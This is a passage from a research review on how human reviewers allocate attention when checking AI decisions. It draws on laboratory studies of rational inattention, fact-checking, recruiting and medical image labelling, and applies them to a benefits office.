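
A benefits office seldom knows the right answer to every case, so economists have mostly tested these conditions in the laboratory, where they set the right answers. Caplin and Dean developed a task in which people look at 100 red and blue balls on a screen and judge how many are red. Dean and Neligh incorporated that work into four experiments with students in New York, reported in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018). There was no time limit, so anyone prepared to count could get every answer right, but very few people did.

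### Counting red and blue balls

In the experiment on incentives, 52 people saw screens with either 49 or 51 red balls, each equally likely, and had to say which. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning $40. Everyone answered 50 questions at each reward level. Average accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% at 5 points to 71% at 40, 72% at 70 and 75% at 95.

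As a group, the participants satisfied both NIAS (they acted sensibly on what they knew) and NIAC (they used their attention where it was worth most). Individually, 81% showed no statistically significant violation of either condition, 17% violated NIAC and 2% violated NIAS. The test is fairly easy to pass, because someone who guessed at every rate or always counted would pass it, and the sample included people close to both extremes.

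Accuracy improved little for the size of the raise. The top rate was nineteen times the bottom one, and average winnings per question rose from 3.3 points to about 72. That is roughly 800 extra points for each extra correct answer, because most of the money rewarded answers that people would have got right for 5 points. But the sums were also small, since Dean and Neligh paid out on only one question in 200, chosen at random. A correct answer at the top rate was therefore worth 19 cents on average, and someone who went from 75% to perfect accuracy on all 50 questions at that rate would have gained about $2.40.

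In another experiment, 28 people faced two sets of 75 questions. In one set, they chose between a sure 50 points and a gamble that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and clearly less if there were 49, so they had little reason to look closely. The other set added a third option, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. When there were 51 red balls, the share of people choosing the original gamble rose from 28% without the third option to 56% with it.

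Adding a rival option doesn't normally make an existing one more popular. Here it gave people a reason to find out how many balls were red, and those who discovered there were 51 then had a reason to take the gamble. A model in which people receive the same signal regardless of the options cannot explain this. A model with a fixed capacity for attention could, because people might redirect that capacity to a more useful distinction.

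### Why the Shannon cost fits poorly

Under the Shannon cost, accuracy in the incentive experiment should be

1/(1 + exp(−r/λ))

where r is the reward in points. An accuracy of 67% at 5 points implies that λ is about 7 points. The formula then predicts over 99% accuracy at 40 points, when the true figure was 71%. To match the 75% accuracy at 95 points, λ would have to be about 85.

Averaging across people exaggerates the gap, because a group of careful and careless people responds more gradually than any one value of λ implies. But Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. They made 221 comparisons, each between one person's accuracy at two rewards. In 66 of these, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the Shannon cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster.

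The Shannon cost also implies that close calls are no harder than clear ones. In the experiment that tested this prediction, 23 people earned $10 for correctly saying whether the number of red balls was above or below a cut-off. The number ranged from 41 to 60 in the widest version, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50. An earlier version of the paper, Dean and Neligh (2017), also included a task with letters instead of balls, where the Shannon prediction held reasonably well. The prediction may therefore fail only when some cases are visibly closer than others.

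Dean and Neligh then looked for costs that fitted better. On the combined data from the incentive and distance experiments, the best was a posterior-separable cost that replaces Shannon entropy with a more flexible form of entropy and makes neighbouring states harder to tell apart. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 647, compared with 1,689 for the Shannon cost. A Shannon cost raised to a power, which is no longer posterior-separable, scored 670 with the same allowance for neighbouring states. The two alternatives fitted the incentive data equally well. The results therefore give much stronger evidence against the Shannon cost than for any particular replacement.

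### When one answer is much more likely

If the cost of attention is uniformly posterior-separable, a reviewer gives no attention when the error rate is below some threshold, such as the 11.9% in the earlier example. Above that threshold, the chance that each answer is right doesn't change with the error rate. Dean and Neligh tested this pattern with 54 people, who earned $10 for correctly distinguishing 47 red balls from 53. The researchers told participants how likely each number was and changed those probabilities between blocks of 50 questions.

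If the more common state represents a correct AI decision and the rarer one an error, the results show how the share of errors caught changes as errors become less frequent.

| Frequency of the rarer state | Rarer state recognised | Common state misjudged | Overall accuracy | Accuracy from always choosing the common state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 23% | 74% | 50% |
| 40% | 62% | 12% | 78% | 60% |
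| 25% | 60% | 10% | 83% | 75% |
| 15% | 49% | 9% | 85% | 85% |

When the rarer state appeared on 15% of screens, people recognised it about half the time. But they also misjudged the common state often enough that, as a group, they did no better than someone who never looked.

Dean and Neligh used each person's choices at even odds to predict the threshold at which that person should stop looking. Of those who should have stopped, between 27% and 35% chose the common state every time, compared with 0 to 13% of those who should have kept looking. The threshold predicts who is more likely to stop, but most people who should have stopped still chose the rarer state at least occasionally. Some may have been looking out of habit and others guessing. In five of six comparisons among people who should have kept looking, the chance that each answer was right stayed about the same when the odds changed.

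Few people ignored the odds altogether. At most 2% significantly violated NIAS when the rarer state made up at least 25% of screens, and 11% did so when it made up 15%.

### People with different attention costs

Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, varied the reward more finely so that they could study individuals instead of group averages. Each of 81 people judged the number of dots on 100 screens. Each screen had between 38 and 42 dots, with each number equally likely. The reward for a correct answer took every whole value from 1 to 100 points, in random order, and the points counted towards a prize of $10 or $20.

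The choices of 70 people were consistent with both NIAS and NIAC. Of these, 42 became significantly more accurate at higher rewards, at least over part of the range, and 28 did not. Some of the 28 may have responded slightly, since a small improvement would be hard to detect with only one question at each reward. Still, an office that introduced accuracy bonuses because of the average result might find that a large minority of its reviewers did not improve.

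Dewan and Neligh compared nine patterns for each of the 42 people who responded. The Shannon cost fitted 19 of them best. A fixed cost was the best fit for ten, whose accuracy stayed low until the reward reached some level and then jumped. A cost based on Tsallis entropy was the best fit for seven, and one that rises with the precision of a noisy signal was the best fit for six. The comparison picks the best of the nine candidates without testing whether that one is correct, so this result doesn't contradict the failures of the Shannon cost in the ball experiments.

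If reviewers differ in the same way, those for whom any review takes a fixed minimum effort would stop opening files sooner than the rest as the AI improved. An office's average catch rate would then fall in steps as individual reviewers stopped reading.

### Tasks where better pay makes no difference

Caplin, Martin and colleagues used data from several such experiments to test whether attention has a fixed capacity. Their No Improving Switches condition requires accuracy to stay the same when only the scale of the reward changes. The accuracy figures below follow from the payoffs they report.

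| Task | Rewards compared | Accuracy at lower reward | Accuracy at higher reward | Fixed capacity rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell 49 red balls from 51 | 5 and 95 points | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Say which of two shapes is more common | 1 and 32 points | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| Count between 38 and 42 dots | Lowest and highest quarter of rewards | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Judge the size of an angle | Lowest and highest quarter of rewards | 45% | 44% | No |
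| Count how many of seven equations are correct | 5 and 95 points | 83% | 84% | No |

The contrast between the dot and angle tasks is especially informative because the same 81 people did both under the same reward scheme. People can count the dots to be sure of the number, but looking longer at an angle does little to show whether it measures 45 degrees or 50. Caplin, Martin and colleagues suggest that people reach their perceptual limit on tasks like the angle one even when the reward is low.

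The equation task, which had 55 participants, is closer to checking a machine's work, but the reason pay made no difference is less clear. Participants were already right 83% of the time for 5 points, so they had less room to improve, and the experiment tested only two rewards. They may also have needed more than 95 points to check more carefully.

In the shapes task, the effect of incentives also depended on difficulty. When one shape outnumbered the other by six, accuracy rose from 72% at 1 point to 80% at 32 points. When the difference was a single shape, accuracy was 58% at 1 point and 59% at 32, though it reached 63% at 16. For a claims office, bonuses are therefore more promising for errors that a reviewer could find by reading further, such as a document the AI did not use, than for judgements where the evidence is still ambiguous after a full reading.

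### Undervalued reminders and planning tools

People can respond to incentives and still allocate their attention badly. One way to test for this is to ask how much more they would pay for help when the reward for completing a task rises. Suppose a reminder raises someone's chance of completing the task from 50% to 70%. An extra dollar of reward is then worth 70 cents to them with the reminder and 50 cents without it, so they should be willing to pay about 20 cents more for the reminder. An observer can check this without knowing how much effort the task takes or how much the person dislikes reminders, as long as those don't change with the reward.

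*Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of test in three experiments. The first, a field experiment with 1,373 users of an online education platform, randomly varied the rewards for completing course modules and for using a tool to plan when to do them. In the second, people could buy reminders to complete a survey three weeks later. An early version of the paper, with 944 participants in that experiment, estimated that people undervalued the reminders by 59%. The published version expanded the experiment to 2,306 people.

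The third experiment measured what people would pay to make a task easier, and varied their opportunities for learning and feedback. In all three experiments, demand for help rose with the reward for completing the task or getting it right, but by less than it should have. Practice and feedback didn't reliably remove the shortfall. Bronchetti and colleagues suggest that people may be uncertain or systematically wrong about how much effort attention takes them.

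A reviewer with the same bias would underuse an optional checklist or search tool even if she cared about accuracy, so low uptake wouldn't prove that the tool is useless. An agency could test the tool by giving it to a random half of its reviewers and comparing their catch rates with those of the other half.

### Attention that follows a reminder

A reminder can also change what people attend to even when it contains no new information. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) had 590 people each make 80 choices between two options. One paid a stated sum plus a lottery ticket. The other paid the total value of some pennies, nickels and dimes plus three coloured boxes, each worth 0, 10 or 20 cents depending on its colour. Participants responded about twice as strongly to a change in the value of the coins as to an equal change in the value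 of the boxes, although 74% of them could later recall every value correctly.

Most participants then saw messages about one randomly chosen coin or box, such as a reminder that 12 pennies were worth 12 cents. Conlon had told them that the item was chosen at random and that being chosen didn't make it more important. Even so, their response to changes in that item rose by 69%. Their response to each of the other items fell by about 10%, and together these declines offset about three quarters of the gain. Total attention showed no statistically detectable change.

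This looks like a fixed budget of attention, but Conlon didn't vary the reward for choosing well, so the budget might have grown with a larger reward. Rational inattention could also explain part of the shift, because a message that states an item's value saves people the effort of working it out.

The theory fits less well with how people treated the items they ignored. Someone who doesn't look at the dimes should assume they are worth their average of 10 cents, so messages about items of average value shouldn't change how often people choose the option. But these messages made people 2.2 percentage points more likely to choose it. People seem to have counted some of what they ignored as worth nothing.

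On average, participants thought they had a 27% chance of winning the lottery, when the true chance was about 10%. Telling them the true chance nonetheless made them 5.1 percentage points more likely to choose the option that came with the lottery, apparently because many had forgotten about it. In a claims office, a reviewer who overlooks a doctor's letter may similarly proceed as if the claimant had never sent one. A screen that highlights the wage record could make her more likely to overlook the letter, even if she already knows what the record contains.

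### Being too sure of a first impression

People who overestimate how much they already know will also underestimate the value of looking further. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, add this bias to a model with Shannon costs. A person starts with an estimate, sees some evidence and revises. The share of the gap between estimate and evidence that they close is

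v/(v + s) − λ/(2φv)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is how uncertain the person believes the first estimate to be, s is the noise in the evidence, both measured as variances, and φ is how much accuracy matters to them.

With v and s both 4, λ at 1 and φ at 2, the person closes 44% of the gap. An overconfident person who believes v is only 2 closes 21%. Very high stakes make the second term negligible but leave the first unchanged, so the overconfident person would still close only 33% of the gap, compared with 50% for someone who knows the true v. In this model, better pay can make up for the effort of attention, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about how much there is to learn.

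Bosch-Rosa and colleagues tested the model on 1,200 people in Germany, who estimated the average age of the people in historical photographs and how far off their estimates would be. For a 1927 photograph of physicists, they expected to be off by about 5 years but were off by 11. After five photographs, two thirds of participants learned whether their estimates had mostly been less or more accurate than they expected. For the next five, everyone could revise their estimates after seeing the ages of fifteen people in the photograph. Half of the participants had to find those ages among 85 irrelevant words.

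Without feedback or irrelevant words, people closed about 60% of the gap. Learning that they had been overconfident raised this by 6.5 percentage points, and adding irrelevant words lowered it by 14. People typically spent over a second longer on the display with irrelevant words but learned less from it, so time spent was again a poor measure of learning.

The model also predicts that clutter harms overconfident people more than others. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues found no such effect in their pre-registered analysis. They did find one in a more detailed analysis, but they ran it after seeing the first result, so it is weaker evidence. The feedback may also have changed how difficult people thought the task was, which makes its effect harder to attribute to confidence alone.

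### From ball counts to case files

These experiments are a better guide to the direction of a reviewer's response to incentives than to its size. They give good reason to expect that people will look harder for errors when finding them is worth more, provided that looking harder helps. But most of the rewards amounted to cents per question, and a reviewer may care much more about a claimant's rent or her own job. Even without a bonus, she might already be looking almost as hard as she can.

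The laboratory tasks were also short, with sessions of the ball experiments usually lasting 45 to 90 minutes. Even in that time, people in the incentive experiment were more accurate in the first block of questions than in later ones. Over a full working day, fatigue could affect accuracy more than any of the differences in pay did.

A lack of feedback is less of an obstacle to applying the results. Dewan and Neligh told people nothing about their accuracy until the end, and many still did better when the rewards were higher. However, participants knew exactly how likely each answer was and how much it would earn them, whereas a claims reviewer has to guess how often the AI is wrong. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' results suggest she may be too confident in that guess.

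The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested error rates of 1% or less, where the theories' predictions differ most about whether anyone will keep looking. Most of the experiments made the possible answers equally likely, and even the rarest state in the ball experiments appeared on 15% of screens. Participants also answered without first seeing a machine's answer, whereas a reviewer starts from a machine's verdict that is usually right and has to decide whether to look for reasons to reject it.

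## Experiments in which people check an AI's output

Someone who can see an AI's answers can match its accuracy by accepting them all without checking them. Comparing her accuracy with the AI's can therefore help show why oversight fails. If she does only as well as the AI alone, she may have chosen not to check. If she does worse, she must have rejected some correct answers, so inattention to the cases can't be the whole explanation. She may have put too much weight on her own evidence or been unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

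### People's accuracy at each level of AI confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) applied this comparison to fact-checking. The analysis, revised in August 2026, uses a function V(x), where x is the AI's probability that a statement is true and V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The AI's probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true.

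Copying the AI means answering "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below. This is right with probability

max{x, 1 − x}

A person who correctly combines the AI's probability with her own evidence never does worse than this.

If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, a designer can use V(x) to predict how accurate they will be under arrangements that nobody has tried. This assumption requires someone who sees 70% to be as accurate as someone who knows only that the AI's figure is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. As with Chen and colleagues' graphs of decision quality, more detailed advice can do harm only if V(x) isn't convex. Hiding the AI's exact probability could then improve people's decisions.

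In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, in which about 65% were true. For each statement, people saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, could follow a link to a Google search, and gave their own probability on a slider. GPT-4o had no internet access, so people could look up facts that it lacked. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities, and they saw the right answer after each statement.

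Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI. The averages are close only because participants did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from copying the AI | People's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
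| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People helped most when the AI's prediction was uncertain. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

Under Shannon costs, a reviewer who is right 62% of the time at even odds would stop checking when the AI's probability was above 62% or below 38%. In those cases she would be exactly as accurate as the AI. This prediction assumes that everyone has the same attention cost and cares only about the final classification, so the participants needn't match it closely. But it suggests that looking too little wasn't the cause of their poor results on the AI's confident answers.

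### A small loss from lower effort

Participants checked statements less when the AI gave a confident rating. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true, and they clicked the search link less often.

To find out how much this mattered, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's probability with people who knew only the overall share of true statements. Seeing the AI's probability reduced the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements for which people used outside sources from 69% to 63%. The researchers then estimated how often people would have been right using only their own evidence.

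| AI's probability | Change in time per statement | Change in accuracy of people's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −0.3 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −0.1 points |

People seem to have chosen to pay less attention, and the choice looks mostly sensible. They saved the most time on statements that the AI rated as probably true, and lost little accuracy there. They lost more accuracy on statements that it rated as probably false, but these were uncommon.

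### Too much faith in one's own evidence

The participants' own probabilities were too extreme. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

People can underuse an AI either by giving its probability too little weight or by giving their own evidence too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by first estimating what people's own evidence was worth when they had no AI, and then seeing how they combined it with the AI's probability. One simple version of their model is

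log odds of final judgement = b × log odds from the AI + c × log odds from own evidence

If the two sources are independent and the statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, both weights should be 1. The fact-checkers had b = 0.8 and c = 1.6, so they gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much. An earlier study of radiologists, also led by Agarwal, found b = 0.26 and c = 0.87, which means the radiologists weighed their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI much too little weight.

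If the AI puts the probability at 80% and a person would put it at 30% from their own evidence alone, the correct combined probability is 63%. The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' give 41%, so both groups would wrongly reject the AI's answer, but for nearly opposite reasons.

Perfect updating would raise the fact-checkers' accuracy by an estimated 2.2 percentage points. Correcting their overconfidence would raise it by 1.7 points, and correcting only the weight they gave the AI would raise it by 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers did not pre-register this part of the analysis.

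Higher pay alone wouldn't correct either mistake, but better feedback might. Reviewers like the fact-checkers would probably gain more from seeing how often their own overrides are right, while reviewers like the radiologists need better evidence of how often the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs make the opposite mistake, though two studies are too few to establish this.

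### Five ways to divide the work

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies. Under two of the policies, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest with or without seeing the AI's probability. Under the other three, people judged every statement and saw either the AI's exact probability, a "stoplight" version with only three possible values, or no AI assessment.

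| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People judge everything with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People judge everything with three-level advice | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
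| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The researchers predicted the results using the V(x) they had estimated in July, and the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

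Letting the AI judge the statements it was confident about, and people judge the rest, improved accuracy by 2.6 points over having people judge every statement with the AI's help. It also took less than half as much human time. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they judged made no significant difference. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing whether the AI or a person should judge each statement.

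These policies maximise average accuracy, which may not be what an agency wants from oversight. Nobody reviews the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. If the AI decides a group of statements with an average confidence of 81%, about 19% of its answers will be wrong, and no one will correct them. The policies also treat all errors as equally bad and rely on the AI's probabilities staying calibrated. If a new data feed made the AI confidently wrong, reviewers would not see those errors.

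### The same task with a 2026 model

V(x) describes how people respond to a probability, so Agarwal and colleagues could use it to estimate the effect of a better model. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, to rate 5,000 of the statements with web search. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time, and the best combination of Sol and people would reach 86.7%.

People would still judge 13.9% of statements under that combination, compared with 45.5% when the AI was GPT-4o. But Sol and a person are about equally accurate on most of those statements, so it matters little who judges them. If people instead judged every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, and human review would increase the number of errors by a quarter.

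The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to incorrect or ambiguous labels in the database. The participants were untrained and spent less than a minute on each statement, so the result may not apply to a benefits reviewer who can phone an employer or request a missing document. But people who can only run the same searches as the AI may have little to add.

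### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In 2020, Athey and colleagues modelled how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Two years later, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reported an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at maths to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, which had measured each respondent's ability.

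Recruiters worked either without an AI or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time, and their instructions included its accuracy. They received feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the remaining 32, and the results below come from those 32. The analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Recruiters also rated their confidence, and Dell'Acqua combined these ratings with their decisions into a score from 1 to 10.

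| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference arose because recruiters with the 75% AI spent extra time. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal information, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

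The evidence for worse decisions is weaker still. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the confidence-weighted score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). This second difference could reflect better-placed confidence more than better interview decisions.

Later accounts overstated the result. Ethan Mollick wrote in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all" (quoted in Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). In the original paper, recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those without AI.

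Collins also points out that if recruiters using the 85% AI had paid no attention and accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time. They were right only 74% of the time because they rejected too many correct recommendations. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overrode about 15% of its recommendations. Chosen inattention can't explain these errors, but overconfidence or distrust of the AI could.

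### Reconciling the two experiments

Effort fell by roughly 40% in both experiments, but the comparisons differ. Dell'Acqua compared people who had AIs of different quality, while Agarwal and colleagues compared statements on which the same AI was more or less confident. Their participants could see which statements most needed checking, whereas a recruiter who knows only that an AI is right 85% of the time has less idea what to check.

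What checking achieves also matters. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a person who makes a fixed effort to check a case always learns the truth. A better AI can then lead her to stop checking cases that still contain errors, as in the earlier example where opening a file takes a fixed effort. V(x) drops suddenly at the point where she stops.

Agarwal and colleagues found no such drop. Their participants could choose how much to search, and even when the AI was unsure and they tried hardest, they were right only 62% of the time, so trying less hard couldn't have made them much less accurate. The recruiters couldn't settle the question by checking either, since they were right only 72% of the time without AI. Better AI could do more harm where opening a file takes a fixed amount of effort and reveals the answer, as it might at a claims desk, but neither experiment tested that case.

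A simpler possibility is that the difference Dell'Acqua found would not replicate. Collins notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in accuracy. The better one was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". A new experiment could describe both AIs identically except for the accuracy figure. If recruiters still spent more time with the worse AI, the wording could not be the reason.

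### The freedom to adjust a prediction

People may want the final say even when they use it poorly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how well American students had done in a maths test. Participants could take a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two predictions for each student were almost identical.

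Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit its prediction unchanged and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. They were also more confident in the result when they could adjust it, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust predictions with large errors than those with small ones, and they adjusted them by smaller amounts.

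Participants could earn a bonus of 15 Swiss francs for a prediction within five percentiles and less for larger errors. But paying more attention probably wouldn't have helped them much, because they saw only nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and the model had used the same profiles. A prediction may be badly wrong because a student did surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, and the profile wouldn't reveal this. Participants were therefore limited by the evidence they had, and they made the predictions less accurate by adjusting them anyway.

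In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, the two researchers suggest that the trade-off between uptake and accuracy depends on the system's reliability and the monitor's expertise. A benefits reviewer with access to documents the software never used might make much better adjustments. The experiment does show that people's willingness to use a system and their confidence in its results are poor evidence that they are correcting its mistakes.

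In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated cases. Incorrect AI support affected participants' judgements most when they saw it before making up their own minds. A reviewer who receives only refused claims always knows the system's decision before assessing the claim.

### Attention and the threshold for evidence

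An AI can also change the kind of error a person makes without changing how many. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case and how much evidence she demands before reporting the one she is looking for:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real targets a person reports, and F is the share of other cases they wrongly report as targets. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who pays less attention should have a lower d′, while someone who only demands more evidence before reporting a target has a higher c.

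Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a particular theme linked some of them. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw only the AI's recommendation had a c 0.19 lower than people working alone, and those who also saw an explanation had a c 0.34 lower. People with AI help therefore needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, but overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly.

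People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity (d′), but their knowledge did not affect their response threshold (c). Comparing only overall accuracy would not have revealed the change in threshold that the experiment found. In a benefits office, a similar change could increase missed errors and reduce false overrides, or do the reverse.

### Why people miss rare targets

Oversight is harder when errors are rare. In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Mackworth described in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, a decline that psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

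*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments quickly disappear, whereas an image or a file stays in view until the person moves on. The vigilance decrement is therefore most relevant to a supervisor who watches a system run, waiting for something to go wrong. The closer parallel for a reviewer who works through a queue of files is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

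Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did. When tools were rare, participants also decided more quickly that none was present. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

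Rational inattention predicts something similar, because looking is worth less when there is probably nothing to find. When targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) suggests that this is because they demand more evidence and stop searching sooner. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, though prevalence affected their search more strongly than reward did. At least part of the effect of rarity therefore seems to be a choice.

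Other misses are harder to describe as choices. People who repeatedly press "absent" can do so by habit before they have taken in what they saw, and they often catch the mistake if they can correct it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An undo button might help with habitual responses, and shorter shifts might help with mind wandering, but neither would persuade someone to look harder if they had decided it wasn't worth the effort.

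### Rare cancer cells on a labelling app

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested several remedies on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In the experiment, 290 users judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type. The problem is similar to checking an AI's output if a blast stands for a wrong AI decision, although these users weren't checking an AI.

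Two thirds of the images needed labels. Of these images, 20% were blasts, and users received no feedback on any of their answers. The other third were test images with known answers. Users received feedback on these, and their performance on them determined their prizes. The researchers made 20% of the test images blasts for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

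When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individual users missed 35 to 40% of the blasts among the images that needed labels and wrongly reported 10 to 15% of the other cells as blasts. When blasts made up 50%, users missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer.

A change in the threshold alone could explain this improvement, even if users were no more attentive. At the middle of each range, users with 20% blasts in the feedback found 62.5% of blasts and had a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, so d′ was about 1.5 and the threshold c was about 0.4. In the standard signal detection model, a user with that d′ would maximise accuracy by setting c at about 0.9 when 20% of cells are blasts. She would then miss 58% of blasts, whereas these users missed 37.5%.

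Whether those misses are too many depends on how much each error matters. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, as in the benefits office, the best c is zero, which gives miss and false-alarm rates of about 23% each. The same threshold is best for someone who considers both errors equally bad but expects half of the cells to be blasts. Balanced feedback can therefore lead people to act as if misses mattered more, even if it doesn't help them tell the cells apart.

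### Combining and correcting judgements

Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the users' probabilities afterwards. They used the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where p is the original probability, f is the corrected one, and the test images supply the values of α and β. They applied it to individual users, and then again to the average of nine users' corrected probabilities.

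| Labels, with 20% blasts in the feedback | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers, yes or no or a probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individual probabilities after correction | 58% | about 3% |
| Majority of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% | not stated |
| Average of nine probabilities after both corrections | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individual users' probabilities raised their miss rate to 58%, almost exactly what the signal detection model predicts for someone who maximises accuracy. Better-calibrated beliefs don't reduce misses if reviewers still act only when an error is more likely than not. An agency that worries more about misses should also have reviewers override at a lower probability of error.

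The group correction worked much better because a simple average discards information. Suppose that only 20% of cells are blasts and that two people independently estimate a 40% chance that a particular cell is a blast. Each has found evidence that it is one, and their combined evidence implies a probability of 64%. Their average is still 40%, so the group would label the cell as healthy. In the experiment, about 75% of the cells with an average rating between 29% and 43% were blasts.

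The group's success also suggests that the misses came largely from the limits of one person's judgement, because the images contained enough information to identify most blasts. A benefits office could similarly ask several reviewers for probabilities and combine them, but this would take several times as much reading.

Combining reviewers' yes-or-no answers by majority vote can increase the share of errors they miss. Epping and colleagues re-examined an earlier laboratory study in which 10% of the cells were blasts. Individual students missed 51% of the blasts, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If three reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently, a majority of them will catch only 35%. If one objection were enough to override the system, the three reviewers would catch 78% of errors, but they would also make many more false overrides.

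### Bursts of errors and planted cases

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and other researchers, two years after the original experiment, tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect. These included making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only adding short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, much as balanced feedback did on DiagnosUs.

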